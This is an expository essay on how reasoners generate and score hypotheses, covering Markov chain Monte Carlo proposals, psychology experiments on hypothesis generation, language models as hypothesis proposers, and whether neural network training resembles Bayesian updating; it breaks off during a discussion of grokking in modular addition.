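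In effect, ε is a threshold for how badly the best hypothesis may do before the reasoner starts looking for another. Choosing a number for ε supplies the probability missing from the doctor's table, that of the fever under the catch-all. This is crude but workable for the scale, but it fails for a coin that the reasoner believes to be fair. If ε is below 1/2 for each side, the fair-coin hypothesis always scores higher, whatever the tosses look like, and if ε is above 1/2, it always scores lower, even if the coin really is fair. With ε below 1/2, a perfectly alternating sequence would therefore never prompt a search for another hypothesis, whereas a model check that counted the changes between heads and tails would quickly detect the pattern.

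### Limiting the damage and detecting the gap

Tempering, expert advice and infra-Bayesianism limit the damage that a missing hypothesis can do, even if the reasoner doesn't notice that anything is missing. Model checking and the Socratic hypothesis detect the gap but don't limit the damage while it lasts. A logical inductor partly does both, because a trader that detects a persistent error profits from it and thereby corrects the price.

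Someone with an incomplete list of hypotheses has good reason to use one method of each type. GrowingHedge, for example, limits the learner's regret after a hypothesis is added, and a good check can lead the learner to add it sooner.

The defender was right about the bettor but gave advice that was too strong. Tempering would not have helped a bettor who considered only fixed biases, because at any power the forecast for the favored side stays at 1/2 or above and the bet still looks worth taking. A bettor who compared the predicted winnings with the actual ones would soon have stopped. But most of these methods include Bayesian updating as a special case or a component. Tempering with a power of 1 is Bayes' rule, and so is weighting a fixed pool of experts under log loss. Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when each of its sets contains a single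 distribution. Gelman and Shalizi use Bayes' rule between checks. The better advice is to keep updating but not to treat a high posterior as evidence that the list of hypotheses is adequate.

These methods help much less with finding the missing hypothesis. Shalizi and colleagues' pool and the logical inductor take in new members, but from a source someone specified in advance. Model checking can reveal where a model fails, as it did with income and voting, but the analyst still has to think of what to try next.

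## Search for hypotheses in people and in algorithms

Thinking of a hypothesis to try next is a kind of search. If the separation claim holds in its computational sense, a programmer should be able to replace the part of a program that suggests hypotheses without changing the final answer. This is true for one widely used family of algorithms, but only if the search can go on forever.

### A search between two hypotheses

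Calculating P(E), the denominator in Bayes' rule, is impractical when the hypothesis space is very large. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* avoids this calculation. The algorithm holds one hypothesis at a time and at each step either keeps it or switches to another. As the run gets longer, the share of steps at which it holds each hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a posterior of 0.2 and B with 0.8. When the algorithm is at A, it proposes B with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. When it is at B, it proposes A with probability 0.5. These probabilities are its *proposal distribution*. The best-known rule for deciding whether to accept a proposal is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. As Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, sets it out, a move from h to h′ has an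 acceptance probability of

min(1, [P(E | h′) P(h′) Q(h | h′)] / [P(E | h) P(h) Q(h′ | h)])

where Q(h′ | h) is the probability of proposing h′ from h. The rule needs only the ratio of the two posteriors, so P(E) cancels out. The two Q terms correct for lopsided proposals, because a hypothesis that comes up too readily has a lower chance of acceptance.

For a move from A to B, the fraction is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.1), which is 20, so the algorithm accepts every such move. For a move from B to A, the fraction is 1/20, so it accepts 5 percent of them. It therefore leaves A on 10 percent of the steps it spends there, and leaves B on 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent. When the shares of A and B are 0.2 and 0.8, 2 percent of all steps go from A to B and 2 percent go back, so the shares stay the same.

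If we make B a hundred times harder to propose, the acceptance rule compensates by making A harder to return to, and the long-run shares are still 0.2 and 0.8. Only the waiting time changes. An algorithm that starts at A first proposes B after ten steps on average in the original example, and after 1,000 steps in the new one. The table gives the probability that it is at B after a given number of steps:

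| Steps after starting at A | B proposed with probability 0.1 | B proposed with probability 0.001 | B never proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The way an algorithm searches doesn't affect the result in the limit, as long as it can reach every hypothesis, but it can largely determine the result when only 50 steps are available. In the last column, the hypotheses that the algorithm can propose form a smaller hypothesis space inside the one that the prior covers. B gets no steps despite its posterior of 0.8, just as if its prior had been zero. Statisticians define realizability in terms of the prior alone, but a reasoner who has to search also needs the search to be able to reach the true hypothesis.

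Dasgupta points out that when the algorithm rejects almost every proposal, this means only that the proposals were worse than the current hypothesis. There may be a much better one that it never proposes, and we could not tell this from its behavior.

The two parts are interchangeable, but they do not work independently. The scores determine which hypothesis the algorithm holds, and its next proposal depends on that hypothesis. The same is true of the chess player if she looks for good moves near the ones that already seem promising.

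### When people have to think of the hypotheses themselves

Kepler first modelled planetary orbits as circles and considered several alternatives before he tried an ellipse. Dasgupta uses him as an example of someone who had trouble generating the right hypothesis, not weighing it. Psychologists can separate the two difficulties in experiments by giving some people the hypotheses and asking others to think of their own.

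Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, start from earlier experiments in which people often made judgments close to what Bayes' rule would give when they had the candidate hypotheses in front of them, but made systematic errors when they had to come up with the hypotheses themselves. In a dissertation that includes a later version of this work, Dasgupta notes that people also stray from Bayes' rule when they have the hypotheses but the problem is unnatural, such as reasoning about rare events or doing explicit calculations.

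In their own experiments, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman told participants that a photograph contained a table and asked how likely it was to also contain an object beginning with C. Some participants were instead asked about "a chair, a curtain, or any other object beginning with C", and others about "a cow, a canoe, or any other object beginning with C". All three questions ask for the same probability, because the named objects already begin with C. But people gave higher estimates when the question named typical objects and lower ones when it named unusual objects.

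Their proposed explanation is that people search roughly as Markov chain Monte Carlo does, but stop early. Suppose the search begins at whatever the question mentions. A chair is quite likely in a room with a table, so most other proposals seem worse and the search stays among objects beginning with C. A cow is so unlikely that almost anything else is an improvement, so the search soon moves away, often to lamps and plates, and the person thinks of many objects that do not begin with C. If people searched for long enough, the starting point would no longer matter and all three questions would get the same answer.

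Mentioning chairs raises people's estimate, but mentioning cows lowers it. Earlier models, in which people retrieve similar cases from memory, can explain the first effect but, as Dasgupta observes, not the second. If people merely forgot to count some possibilities, mentioning cows should also raise the estimate, since it reminds them of one more. A model in which the current idea affects the next one can explain both effects.

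The same account also explains a stranger finding from psychology, that people sometimes judge an outcome less probable after hearing weak evidence in its favor. Dasgupta simulated diagnosis with eight diseases, four of the stomach and gut and four of the lungs and airways. A patient could have any combination of them, giving 256 hypotheses. The simulated doctor had to judge whether a stomach or gut disease was responsible for fever, nausea and fatigue. Adding that the patient's grandmother had had stomach cancer raised the prior of that disease from 0.05 to 0.06, so the correct probability rose slightly. With a limited number of samples, the simulated doctor's estimate fell, because the search began at an improbable cancer and moved away from it.

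Another established finding is that people assign a lower probability to hypotheses they thought of themselves than other people do when given the same hypotheses. On this account, someone who has to search for the two most likely diagnoses comes across several others and reserves some probability for them, while someone who is given those two tends to consider only them. A doctor who thinks of typhoid herself may therefore consider it less probable than a colleague who reads it in her notes, although they have the same evidence.

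It is harder to show that people use this particular algorithm. Dasgupta does not claim that they follow it in every detail, and says that other methods whose successive samples resemble one another might produce similar errors. The model also predicts larger errors when people are under time pressure or have something else to remember, but experiments only partly confirmed this. The general idea that what comes to mind now depends on what came to mind before has support elsewhere. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models several kinds of judgment at once, also starts from this observation.

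### Keeping one hypothesis until it fails

A learner could save effort by holding a single hypothesis, keeping it while the evidence fits and otherwise drawing a new one at random from the current posterior. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) showed that a group of such learners can match Bayes' rule even though no individual does.

In one of their tasks, red blocks turned on a machine five times in six, green blocks three times in six and blue blocks once in six. Participants then guessed the original color of a block that had lost its paint, and could revise the guess after each try on the machine. To see how the strategy works, suppose 900 learners begin with 300 guessing each color, and the block turns the machine on. Each learner keeps her guess with a probability equal to its likelihood, so 250 of the learners who guessed red, 150 who guessed green and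 50 who guessed blue keep their guesses. The other 450 draw again from the posterior, which is 5/9 red, 3/9 green and 1/9 blue, adding another 250, 150 and 50. The totals are 500, 300 and 100, which match the posterior.

Bonawitz and colleagues compared this with a strategy in which each learner draws a fresh guess from the posterior every time. Both strategies give the same group totals, but a learner who keeps a surviving hypothesis is "sticky", meaning she is more likely to repeat her last answer than a learner who draws afresh. In three experiments, the behavior of adults and preschool children was consistent with the sticky strategy.

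The strategy reduces the computation needed for updating, but it assumes that the hypotheses have already been generated. A learner whose guess fails has to draw a new one from the posterior, which requires the probability of every hypothesis. This was feasible because there were three colors in one task and 16 possible causal patterns in the other. (Blocks of two colors either did or did not light up red and yellow blocks on contact, which gives four yes-or-no questions.) Kepler could not have done the same, because he would have needed the probability of every possible orbit.

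The result suggests an unusual view of subjective probability. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, proposes that a person's probability for a hypothesis is her tendency to produce it when her mind samples from an internal model of the world. Taken strictly, this would largely undermine the separation claim for people, because how readily an idea comes to mind would be the same thing as how strongly the person believes it. The experiments with ready-made hypotheses are some evidence against this strict reading, because people can often judge sensibly how probable an idea is even if it would never have occurred to them. But a defender could reply that hearing the idea changes what the mind samples next, as the cow and the canoe did.

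### Building a rule from an example

These accounts explain little about how someone first constructs a hypothesis. Bramley, Rothe and colleagues compared two ways of constructing one in *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*. They used a task like the game Zendo, in which players try to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of colored pieces.

Their 30 participants each worked on ten rules, from "there's a red" to one about pieces stacked on top of each other. For each rule, they saw one arrangement that followed it, built seven more to test their ideas, and then said which of eight new arrangements followed it. They got 66 percent right, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were better at recognizing arrangements that broke the rule (76 percent) than ones that followed it (57 percent), and did worst on the rule "all are blue or small".

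A program can generate candidate rules from the top down by combining logical words at random according to a grammar, then check each rule against the evidence. Simple rules come up more often than complicated ones, so the grammar also serves as a prior. But the method is wasteful, since about 20 percent of the rules it produced were true of any arrangement ("all cones are red or not red") and another 15 percent contradicted themselves.

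Bramley and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from an arrangement known to follow the rule. The program picks a piece and selects one of its features, for example that it is red. Half the time it stops there, and otherwise it adds another feature, such as being medium-sized. It then counts the pieces that fit the description and turns the count into a rule, perhaps "exactly one piece is red and medium-sized". Every rule it produces is true of at least one example. Of 10,000 initial rules built this way, an average of 610 were still consistent with everything a participant had seen, compared with 352 from the grammar.

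With 10,000 rules to choose from, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 70 percent for building from examples and 72 percent for the grammar. With 100 rules or fewer, building from examples was more accurate. We would expect this pattern from the two-hypothesis search, in which better proposals matter less as search time grows.

Building hypotheses from examples also matched people's behaviour better than the grammar did, but the evidence is thin. Bramley and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, and random guessing was the best-fitting model for 17 of the 30 participants. Of the other 13, the example-based method best fitted ten and the grammar three.

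The example-based method also has a limitation, because it can only produce rules that are true of an example it has seen. This is harmless if the examples are correctly labeled. But if someone has wrongly marked an arrangement as following the rule, reasoning from that arrangement may never lead to the true rule.

### Reusing earlier searches

People rarely have to search for hypotheses from scratch. A doctor who has diagnosed influenza in many feverish patients thinks of it at once when she sees another fever. Researchers call this reuse of past inferences *amortization*, after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over many years.

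In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reuse an earlier search for hypotheses. They asked 84 people pairs of questions, each pair about the same photograph. The first question asked about objects beginning with one letter and gave typical examples, unusual examples or none. The second gave no examples and added another letter, such as "an object starting with C or R". If people began the second search afresh, the wording of the first question should not affect it.

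Unusual examples in the first question lowered the answer to the second. Typical examples raised the first answer but had no clear effect on the second. People who gave high answers to one question also tended to give high answers to the other, with an average correlation of 0.55. This correlation is weaker evidence for reuse, because anyone who thinks objects beginning with C are common should also think objects beginning with C or R are common.

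A second experiment tested what people reuse from the first question when they answer the second. Its 80 participants had to remember a string of digits during one of the two questions, which presumably left them less capacity for searching. If people keep the ideas from the first question, a shorter first search gives them fewer biased ideas to carry over. If they keep only the answer, a shorter first search makes that answer less accurate, so the second should be less accurate too. The results favored the second possibility, that people store a summary. However, people who merely wanted their two answers to look consistent might behave in much the same way.

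Reuse is efficient when new problems resemble old ones, but it leads to errors when they don't. For example, a doctor who trained where nobody had typhoid will be slow to think of it. Reuse also weakens computational separation over longer periods. At any one moment, we can distinguish the diagnoses that occur to the doctor from her judgment of them, but those diagnoses occur to her because of judgments she made in earlier cases.

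### Does Bayes' rule explain the search?

According to *predictive processing*, a theory in neuroscience and psychology, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal models to reduce the prediction errors. Its advocates hope to explain all of cognition as Bayesian inference at many levels. In *Scientists Invent New Hypotheses, Do Brains?*, Fresco and Elber-Dorozko (2024) object that a theory of all cognition needs to explain how brains arrive at new hypotheses, and that predictive processing does not seem to have the resources to do so.

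They divide the existing models into two types. Models of thinking can generate hypotheses, but do not specify how a brain could implement them and rely on structures that predictive processing does not supply. Models closer to brain anatomy stay within predictive processing but fail to explain important abilities, such as sorting things into categories or learning from a few examples. The challenge for the theory's defenders is to connect the two types using only Bayesian machinery.

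The simulated doctor's search, for example, tended to move between diseases of the same group and began with a disease the question suggested. Dasgupta chose these features because they seemed psychologically plausible and reproduced known errors, but Bayes' rule implies neither of them. The Metropolis-Hastings rule would eventually have converged to the same posterior with any other proposals that could reach every disease. Evolution or past learning may well have given the brain good proposals, and amortization is one suggestion about how. But this is a hypothesis about the brain's history and does not follow from the claim that the brain is Bayesian.

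### Language models as a source of proposals

A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can suggest explanations in ordinary language, so programmers can use it to propose hypotheses in a search. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, a language model proposed general rules in English to explain a few examples and turned them into computer programs, which the system then tested on the examples. In 2024 Piriyakulkij and colleagues added probabilities, so that a program could consider several rules at once and choose experiments to tell them apart.

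Most methods for approximating a posterior are poorly suited to hypotheses written in English. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) explains that these methods usually require hypotheses of a fixed length that can be changed by tiny amounts to see whether they improve, and sentences don't meet either requirement. Proposing hypotheses and scoring them still works, because it requires only a source of sentences and a way to compare them.

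*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent results. Each hypothesis consists of an English description and a program that carries it out. The prior favors short descriptions, and the likelihood depends on how well the program's output matches the evidence. The system keeps a small pool of hypotheses. When a new example arrives, the language model suggests revisions to the pool. The system then reweighs every hypothesis by how well it explains all the examples so far, drops weak hypotheses and duplicates strong ones.

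They tested the system on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, which people had learned from examples in an earlier study. The program from that study searched through up to 500,000 candidates for each new example. The new system used only five proposals, yet its accuracy across the rules was much closer to people's, and it learned at a more human pace. On 100 of the rules, they compared how closely three models followed people's progress from one example to the next, and theirs came closest on 70. The language model alone did not solve the problems or perform like the people.

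People's answers can also depend on the order of the evidence, which should not affect an exact Bayesian. In one experiment, participants saw numbers from an unknown set and had to guess which other numbers belonged to it. If the sequence began 30, 31, 33, they settled on numbers close to 30 and kept that guess even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. If 31 came near the end, they settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. The system reproduced both results. When the researchers cut its pool from 70 hypotheses to 20, its early hypotheses persisted more strongly, as people's did when they had to remember other numbers at the same time.

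These mostly measure how closely a system resembles people, which is different from how well it finds the truth. On a version of Zendo, giving the system more computing power eventually made it less like the participants. Piriyakulkij and colleagues left out models with further training in step-by-step reasoning because they wanted many plausible guesses rather than one best answer. Their finding that a language model fails by itself therefore doesn't show how models with that training would do.

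The system uses its scores to choose experiments as well as to filter hypotheses. Because it keeps several weighted hypotheses, it can calculate which of the experiments suggested by the language model should change their probabilities most. In a simulated shopping task, the researchers gave the system a complete list of products and had it ask customers questions. It chose more informative questions than a language model did alone, and found the right product more often. The list made hypothesis generation unnecessary, so the improvement came from keeping track of probabilities.

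A language model can also guide a search through a space of hypotheses that someone else has defined. In *Language and Experience* (2025), a program learns the rules of simple video games by playing them and by reading messages about them. Even with five kinds of object, there are more than 10^20 possible sets of rules. The program keeps 20 of these sets at a time and changes one rule at each attempt, such as what happens when two objects touch. If a message warns about the yellow object, the language model makes the program more likely to propose the rule "yellow kills the player". The program normally runs one round of this search for every 20 steps of play, but it runs 20 rounds when an unfamiliar object appears or its character dies, which is when its current theories are most likely to be inadequate. But it can never consider a kind of rule that its designers left out, even if a message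 describes that rule clearly.

### Can good scoring make up for poor proposals?

Scoring is very good at discarding bad hypotheses, so a system can propose many candidates. Suppose each proposal independently has a one in ten chance of being the right rule. Five proposals then include the rule with a probability of 41 percent, and 35 proposals with a probability of 97 percent. If the chance is one in a million, 35 proposals almost certainly miss the rule, and even 500,000 include it with a probability of only 39 percent, while if the chance is zero, adding proposals does not help.

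A Bayesian program in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) starts by showing a language model one picture that follows a hidden rule and asking it for five possible rules about each of seven features, including color, shape and stacking. It then turns the 35 suggestions into code, scores them on labeled pictures and keeps a pool of 25. Asking about each feature separately is sensible, because 35 answers to one general question might be variations on the same idea. But a rule about the total number of blocks doesn't fit any of the seven features, so the model is less likely to suggest it, and if it is missing, reweighing the other rules won't produce it.

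Even if the right hypothesis is among the proposals, its score may be wrong. The Metropolis-Hastings rule needs the proposal probabilities to correct for proposals that favor some hypotheses over others. Without these Q terms, the algorithm in the two-hypothesis example would accept a quarter of the moves from B to A. In the long run it would spend 56 percent of its steps on A and 44 percent on B, although B is four times as probable.

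Methods that weight a pool of proposals need the same correction. Each hypothesis should have a weight equal to its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability of proposing it. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes scientific models as computer programs. The system cannot compute the probability that the language model will propose a given program in a given context, so it omits the correction and uses the likelihood alone. This would be exact if the language model proposed programs in proportion to their prior probabilities. But the language model receives the previous program and feedback on it before proposing the next, so its proposals already reflect the data.

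After one toss of heads, the fair coin from the opening example has a posterior of 2/3 and the quarter coin 1/3. Suppose a language model has seen the toss and already proposes the coins in those proportions. If we then weight each proposal by the likelihood of heads, we count the same toss twice, and the fair coin gets 4/5, which is the correct posterior after two heads. This hardly matters when one hypothesis fits far better than any other, because that hypothesis gets the most weight either way. When several fit about equally well, the weights favor whatever the language model tends to suggest and are no longer a reliable measure of uncertainty.

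Scoring is also less independent if it relies on a language model. In the shopping task, a program could not check whether a customer's answer suited a particular shampoo, so the language model had to estimate the likelihood. Systems that translate an English rule into code can mistranslate it and so reject a correct rule. Running a program on the evidence is still a much better check, because the result does not depend on how plausible the rule sounded to the model that proposed it.

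Scoring can improve proposals indirectly, by showing the proposer which earlier attempts came closest. In the list experiment, the system matched people less well when it had to process all the examples at once instead of revising its hypotheses as examples arrived. This feedback helps only if the proposer can use the earlier attempts to find a better one.

The comparison between five proposals and 500,000 also leaves out the computation used to train the language model. The model was trained on an enormous amount of text, including many descriptions of rules and programs, which made good suggestions likely. In that sense it is the extreme case of amortization. On a rule unlike anything in its training, five proposals would probably not be enough, and the older program's slow search through a fixed language of rules might do better, if that language could express the rule.

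## Whether training a neural network creates new hypotheses

A language model can propose good hypotheses because training has adjusted its weights. The advocate of separation on LessWrong remarked that deep learning, unlike formal Bayesian updating, brings hypotheses into use during training, but did not say what counts as a hypothesis in a network. The natural candidate is a *function*, a rule that gives an output for every possible input. A network computes exactly one function for each setting of its weights, so the possible settings define a hypothesis space.

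Training usually starts from random weights and changes them by *gradient descent*. The algorithm measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which multiplies the input, and it should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is −16, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3. *Stochastic gradient descent* estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

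The argument against the advocate's remark is that the network's designer fixes in advance every function it can compute. For example, a single artificial neuron with two binary inputs outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. It can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, but no values of w₁, w₂ and b will make it compute "exactly one input is 1" or its opposite. If one of those two is the true function, the neuron will never learn it. A second layer of neurons would make both computable, but the designer has to add that layer.

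The case for the remark is that training holds only one setting of the weights at a time. It doesn't list those 14 functions, assign probabilities to the alternatives, or compare how well they fit the data. In a large network, it can arrive at a function that nobody had written down or thought of.

Both descriptions are correct, because they refer to different hypothesis spaces, one latent and the other explicit. Training never enlarges the set of functions the network could compute, but it makes a different function explicit at almost every step. Researchers still disagree about whether this process produces a result that Bayesian updating over the same latent space would not.

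### The functions that random weights produce

Bayesian updating needs a prior. For a neural network, we can define the prior probability of a function as the probability that the network computes it with its random starting weights. This prior is far from uniform, because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a row of 128 zeros and ones, one output per combination. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions, and the main network, which had ten layers, could compute them all. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard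 compression method could make its row, so a row of 128 zeros counts as simple and a typical row of coin flips as complex.

If every function were equally probable, nearly every draw would produce a complex one, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 2^80 times as many functions with a complexity of 100 bits as with 20. But in the network with the usual spread of starting weights, the probability of an individual function roughly halved with each extra bit. The two effects cancelled, so the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one.

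If a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit them, and for each unseen input, exactly half of those functions output 1. A Bayesian learner with equal priors on all the functions would give a probability of 1/2 to every unseen output, however regular the pattern so far. Realizability holds, since the true function has a positive prior, but the learner learns nothing about the unseen inputs by updating. To do so, it needs a prior that favors some of the functions that fit over others.

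Earlier work had found the same bias toward simple functions but could not easily change it, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias. They estimated that, with the widest spread, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. After training on 64 inputs, the network with the widest spread did much worse on simple targets than the one with the stronger bias.

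They then tried to predict what training would find. A function wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying this probability by the prior gives an approximate posterior. The prediction captured the main trends in how complex the trained networks' functions were, for three target functions, several sizes of training set and both spreads of starting weights.

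This is good evidence that the prior matters, since the training algorithm stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, because the spread of the starting weights also determines where gradient descent begins and could affect the search in other ways. A wider spread also worsened performance on standard image datasets, but those problems were too large for the researchers to calculate the posterior.

The bias resembles the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's probability with each extra bit of length, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two may be linked. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims that the ordinary practice of keeping weights small during training already acts as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Sterkenburg doubts that calling the network prior a stand-in for Solomonoff's is useful or even meaningful, since every predictor favors simplicity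 by some measure. The experiments show what the network prior favors whether or not the comparison holds.

### Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

A more direct test compares individual functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They stopped each run when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They identified each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. For comparison, they drew a million functions from an approximate Bayesian posterior based on the prior from random weights.

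The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 percent of the trained networks and 99.96 percent of the draws from the posterior. A few dozen functions made up 90 percent of each sample, and training usually found each of them at a rate within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The trained networks misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, compared with 1.61 percent for the posterior. Results were broadly similar with other network designs, other training algorithms and a set of film reviews.

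One explanation for how a downhill search could match a posterior adds random noise to each step. If the loss is the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, and the noise has the right size and is the same in every direction, the weights keep moving and, in the long run, spend time at each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that stochastic gradient descent would behave similarly if its noise met this kind of condition. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) still uses this connection, and turns the noisy process into something very close to ordinary stochastic gradient descent by taking finite steps and leaving out the Metropolis-Hastings correction. Without that correction, however, the way a sampling algorithm searches can affect its long-run answer.

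Real training also stops long before it could have explored the whole weight space. Mingard and colleagues prefer an explanation that doesn't require full exploration. If one function occupies vastly more of the weight space than another, a search is likely to find it first. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to reach the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

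On this explanation, the match should weaken when no function dominates, and it did. When the researchers replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones, the trained networks' error was 13.4 percent and the posterior's was 5.8 percent. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the posterior sample but only 24.3 percent of the trained networks. Gradient descent found nearly all the functions the posterior favored, but also many others. The main result therefore depends on clean data. It also depends on having two categories, test sets of at most 100 images and an approximation that treats the network's layers as infinitely wide.

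Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that good generalization does not require the biases of the training algorithm. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network happened to fit the data, and got competitive results. The search itself may matter more than this result suggests, because later experiments of the same kind, using up to 32 training examples, found that gradient descent did better. But a third group used more data and a different method, and found that typical networks that fit the data did as well as trained ones.

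Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, and the smallest network had about 76,000 of them. Drawing weights until a network fit 600 images would have taken far too long. They used a random walk that is less likely to return to accuracy levels it has already visited often, which let them estimate how many networks there were at each level. The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network on digits and on pictures of clothing. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image:

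| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap between the random and trained networks narrows with more data, as Pakman and colleagues expected, and they conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce. For digits, though, the gap narrows only in percentage points. With 30 images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In these networks, at least, gradient descent added something that conditioning on the training data did not. The networks were small and unusual, and Pakman and colleagues do not claim to model modern large-scale training.

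### Fixed and learned features

Before a network produces its output, its layers compute intermediate quantities called *features*. As Wilson explains, most statistical models combine features that someone chose in advance, such as powers of x, and learn only how much weight to give each. A network also learns the features themselves. Suppose the task is to estimate the angle of a face in a photograph. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have very different pixels, so a model that compares pixels treats them as different. A network can learn features that are similar for both photographs.

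Training creates hardly any new hypotheses when a network's layers are extremely wide and the training steps are extremely small. Each weight then barely moves, and the features stay close to their random initial state. The *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of how similar two inputs are, describes training in this case and stays fixed throughout.

In this regime, gradient descent can match Bayesian updating exactly. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂ and the only training example requires an output of 1. Both weights start at independent random values from the same bell curve, centered on zero. The slope of the squared error is the same for both, so every step changes them equally. Weights that start at 0.9 and −0.5 end at 1.2 and −0.2, which sum to 1 and still differ by 1.4. Suppose a Bayesian starts with the same bell curve as the prior for each weight and learns that the sum is 1.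 Because the weights are independent and have the same bell curve, their sum carries no information about their difference, so the Bayesian's probabilities for the difference don't change. If we train many networks from different random starts, their final weights will follow the Bayesian posterior.

Each run held only one pair of weights and never scored another. As a group, these runs still matched Bayes' rule, much like the learners who each kept one guess about a block's color until it proved wrong. So training doesn't necessarily depart from Bayesian updating just because it evaluates one function at a time.

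Ordinary networks only partly resemble this limit. When Mingard and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to classify digits as odd or even, its average error was 1.69 percent, close to that of the trained networks. But the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 percent of what gradient descent had found.

The advocate's phrase "on the fly" fits much better when a network learns its features than when its features stay fixed. If they are fixed, a mathematician can write down the posterior over all the functions before anyone trains a network, and only the data are left to discover. When the network learns its features, training also produces its measure of similarity.

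This also limits what we can conclude from the close match on handwritten digits. The approximate posterior came from the infinitely wide limit. In that limit, the network's internal representations do not depend on the labels it is learning, according to *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the theory. If a posterior without feature learning predicts the trained networks so well, feature learning probably mattered little for that task. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that feature learning is likely to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and that researchers are only beginning to understand it.

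Learning features can be consistent with Bayes' rule. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) analyzes wide networks at a finer scale that tracks very improbable outcomes. It proves that, at this scale, the posterior selects a kernel that depends on the data and differs from the fixed one, unless all the training labels are zero. This kernel is the best tradeoff between how rare a kernel would be under random weights and how well it fits the labels. The advocate was right that useful features can emerge during training without anyone proposing them. But a Bayesian with a prior over every setting of the weights would also change the features, so training differs from formal updating in how it arrives at them.

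### How a network learns to add on a circle

Researchers can watch this happen in a small network that learns *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 is 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on only some of them. It soon memorizes the answers to those pairs but fails on the rest. After many more passes through the same examples, it starts getting the rest right too. Power and colleagues identified this delayed generalization and called it *grokking*, as *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) recounts.

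Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) were computing after they had grokked. The network represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. It does this with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa × cos θb − sin θa × sin θb

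Here θ is a whole number of turns divided by 113. In effect, each possible answer c gets a score of cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

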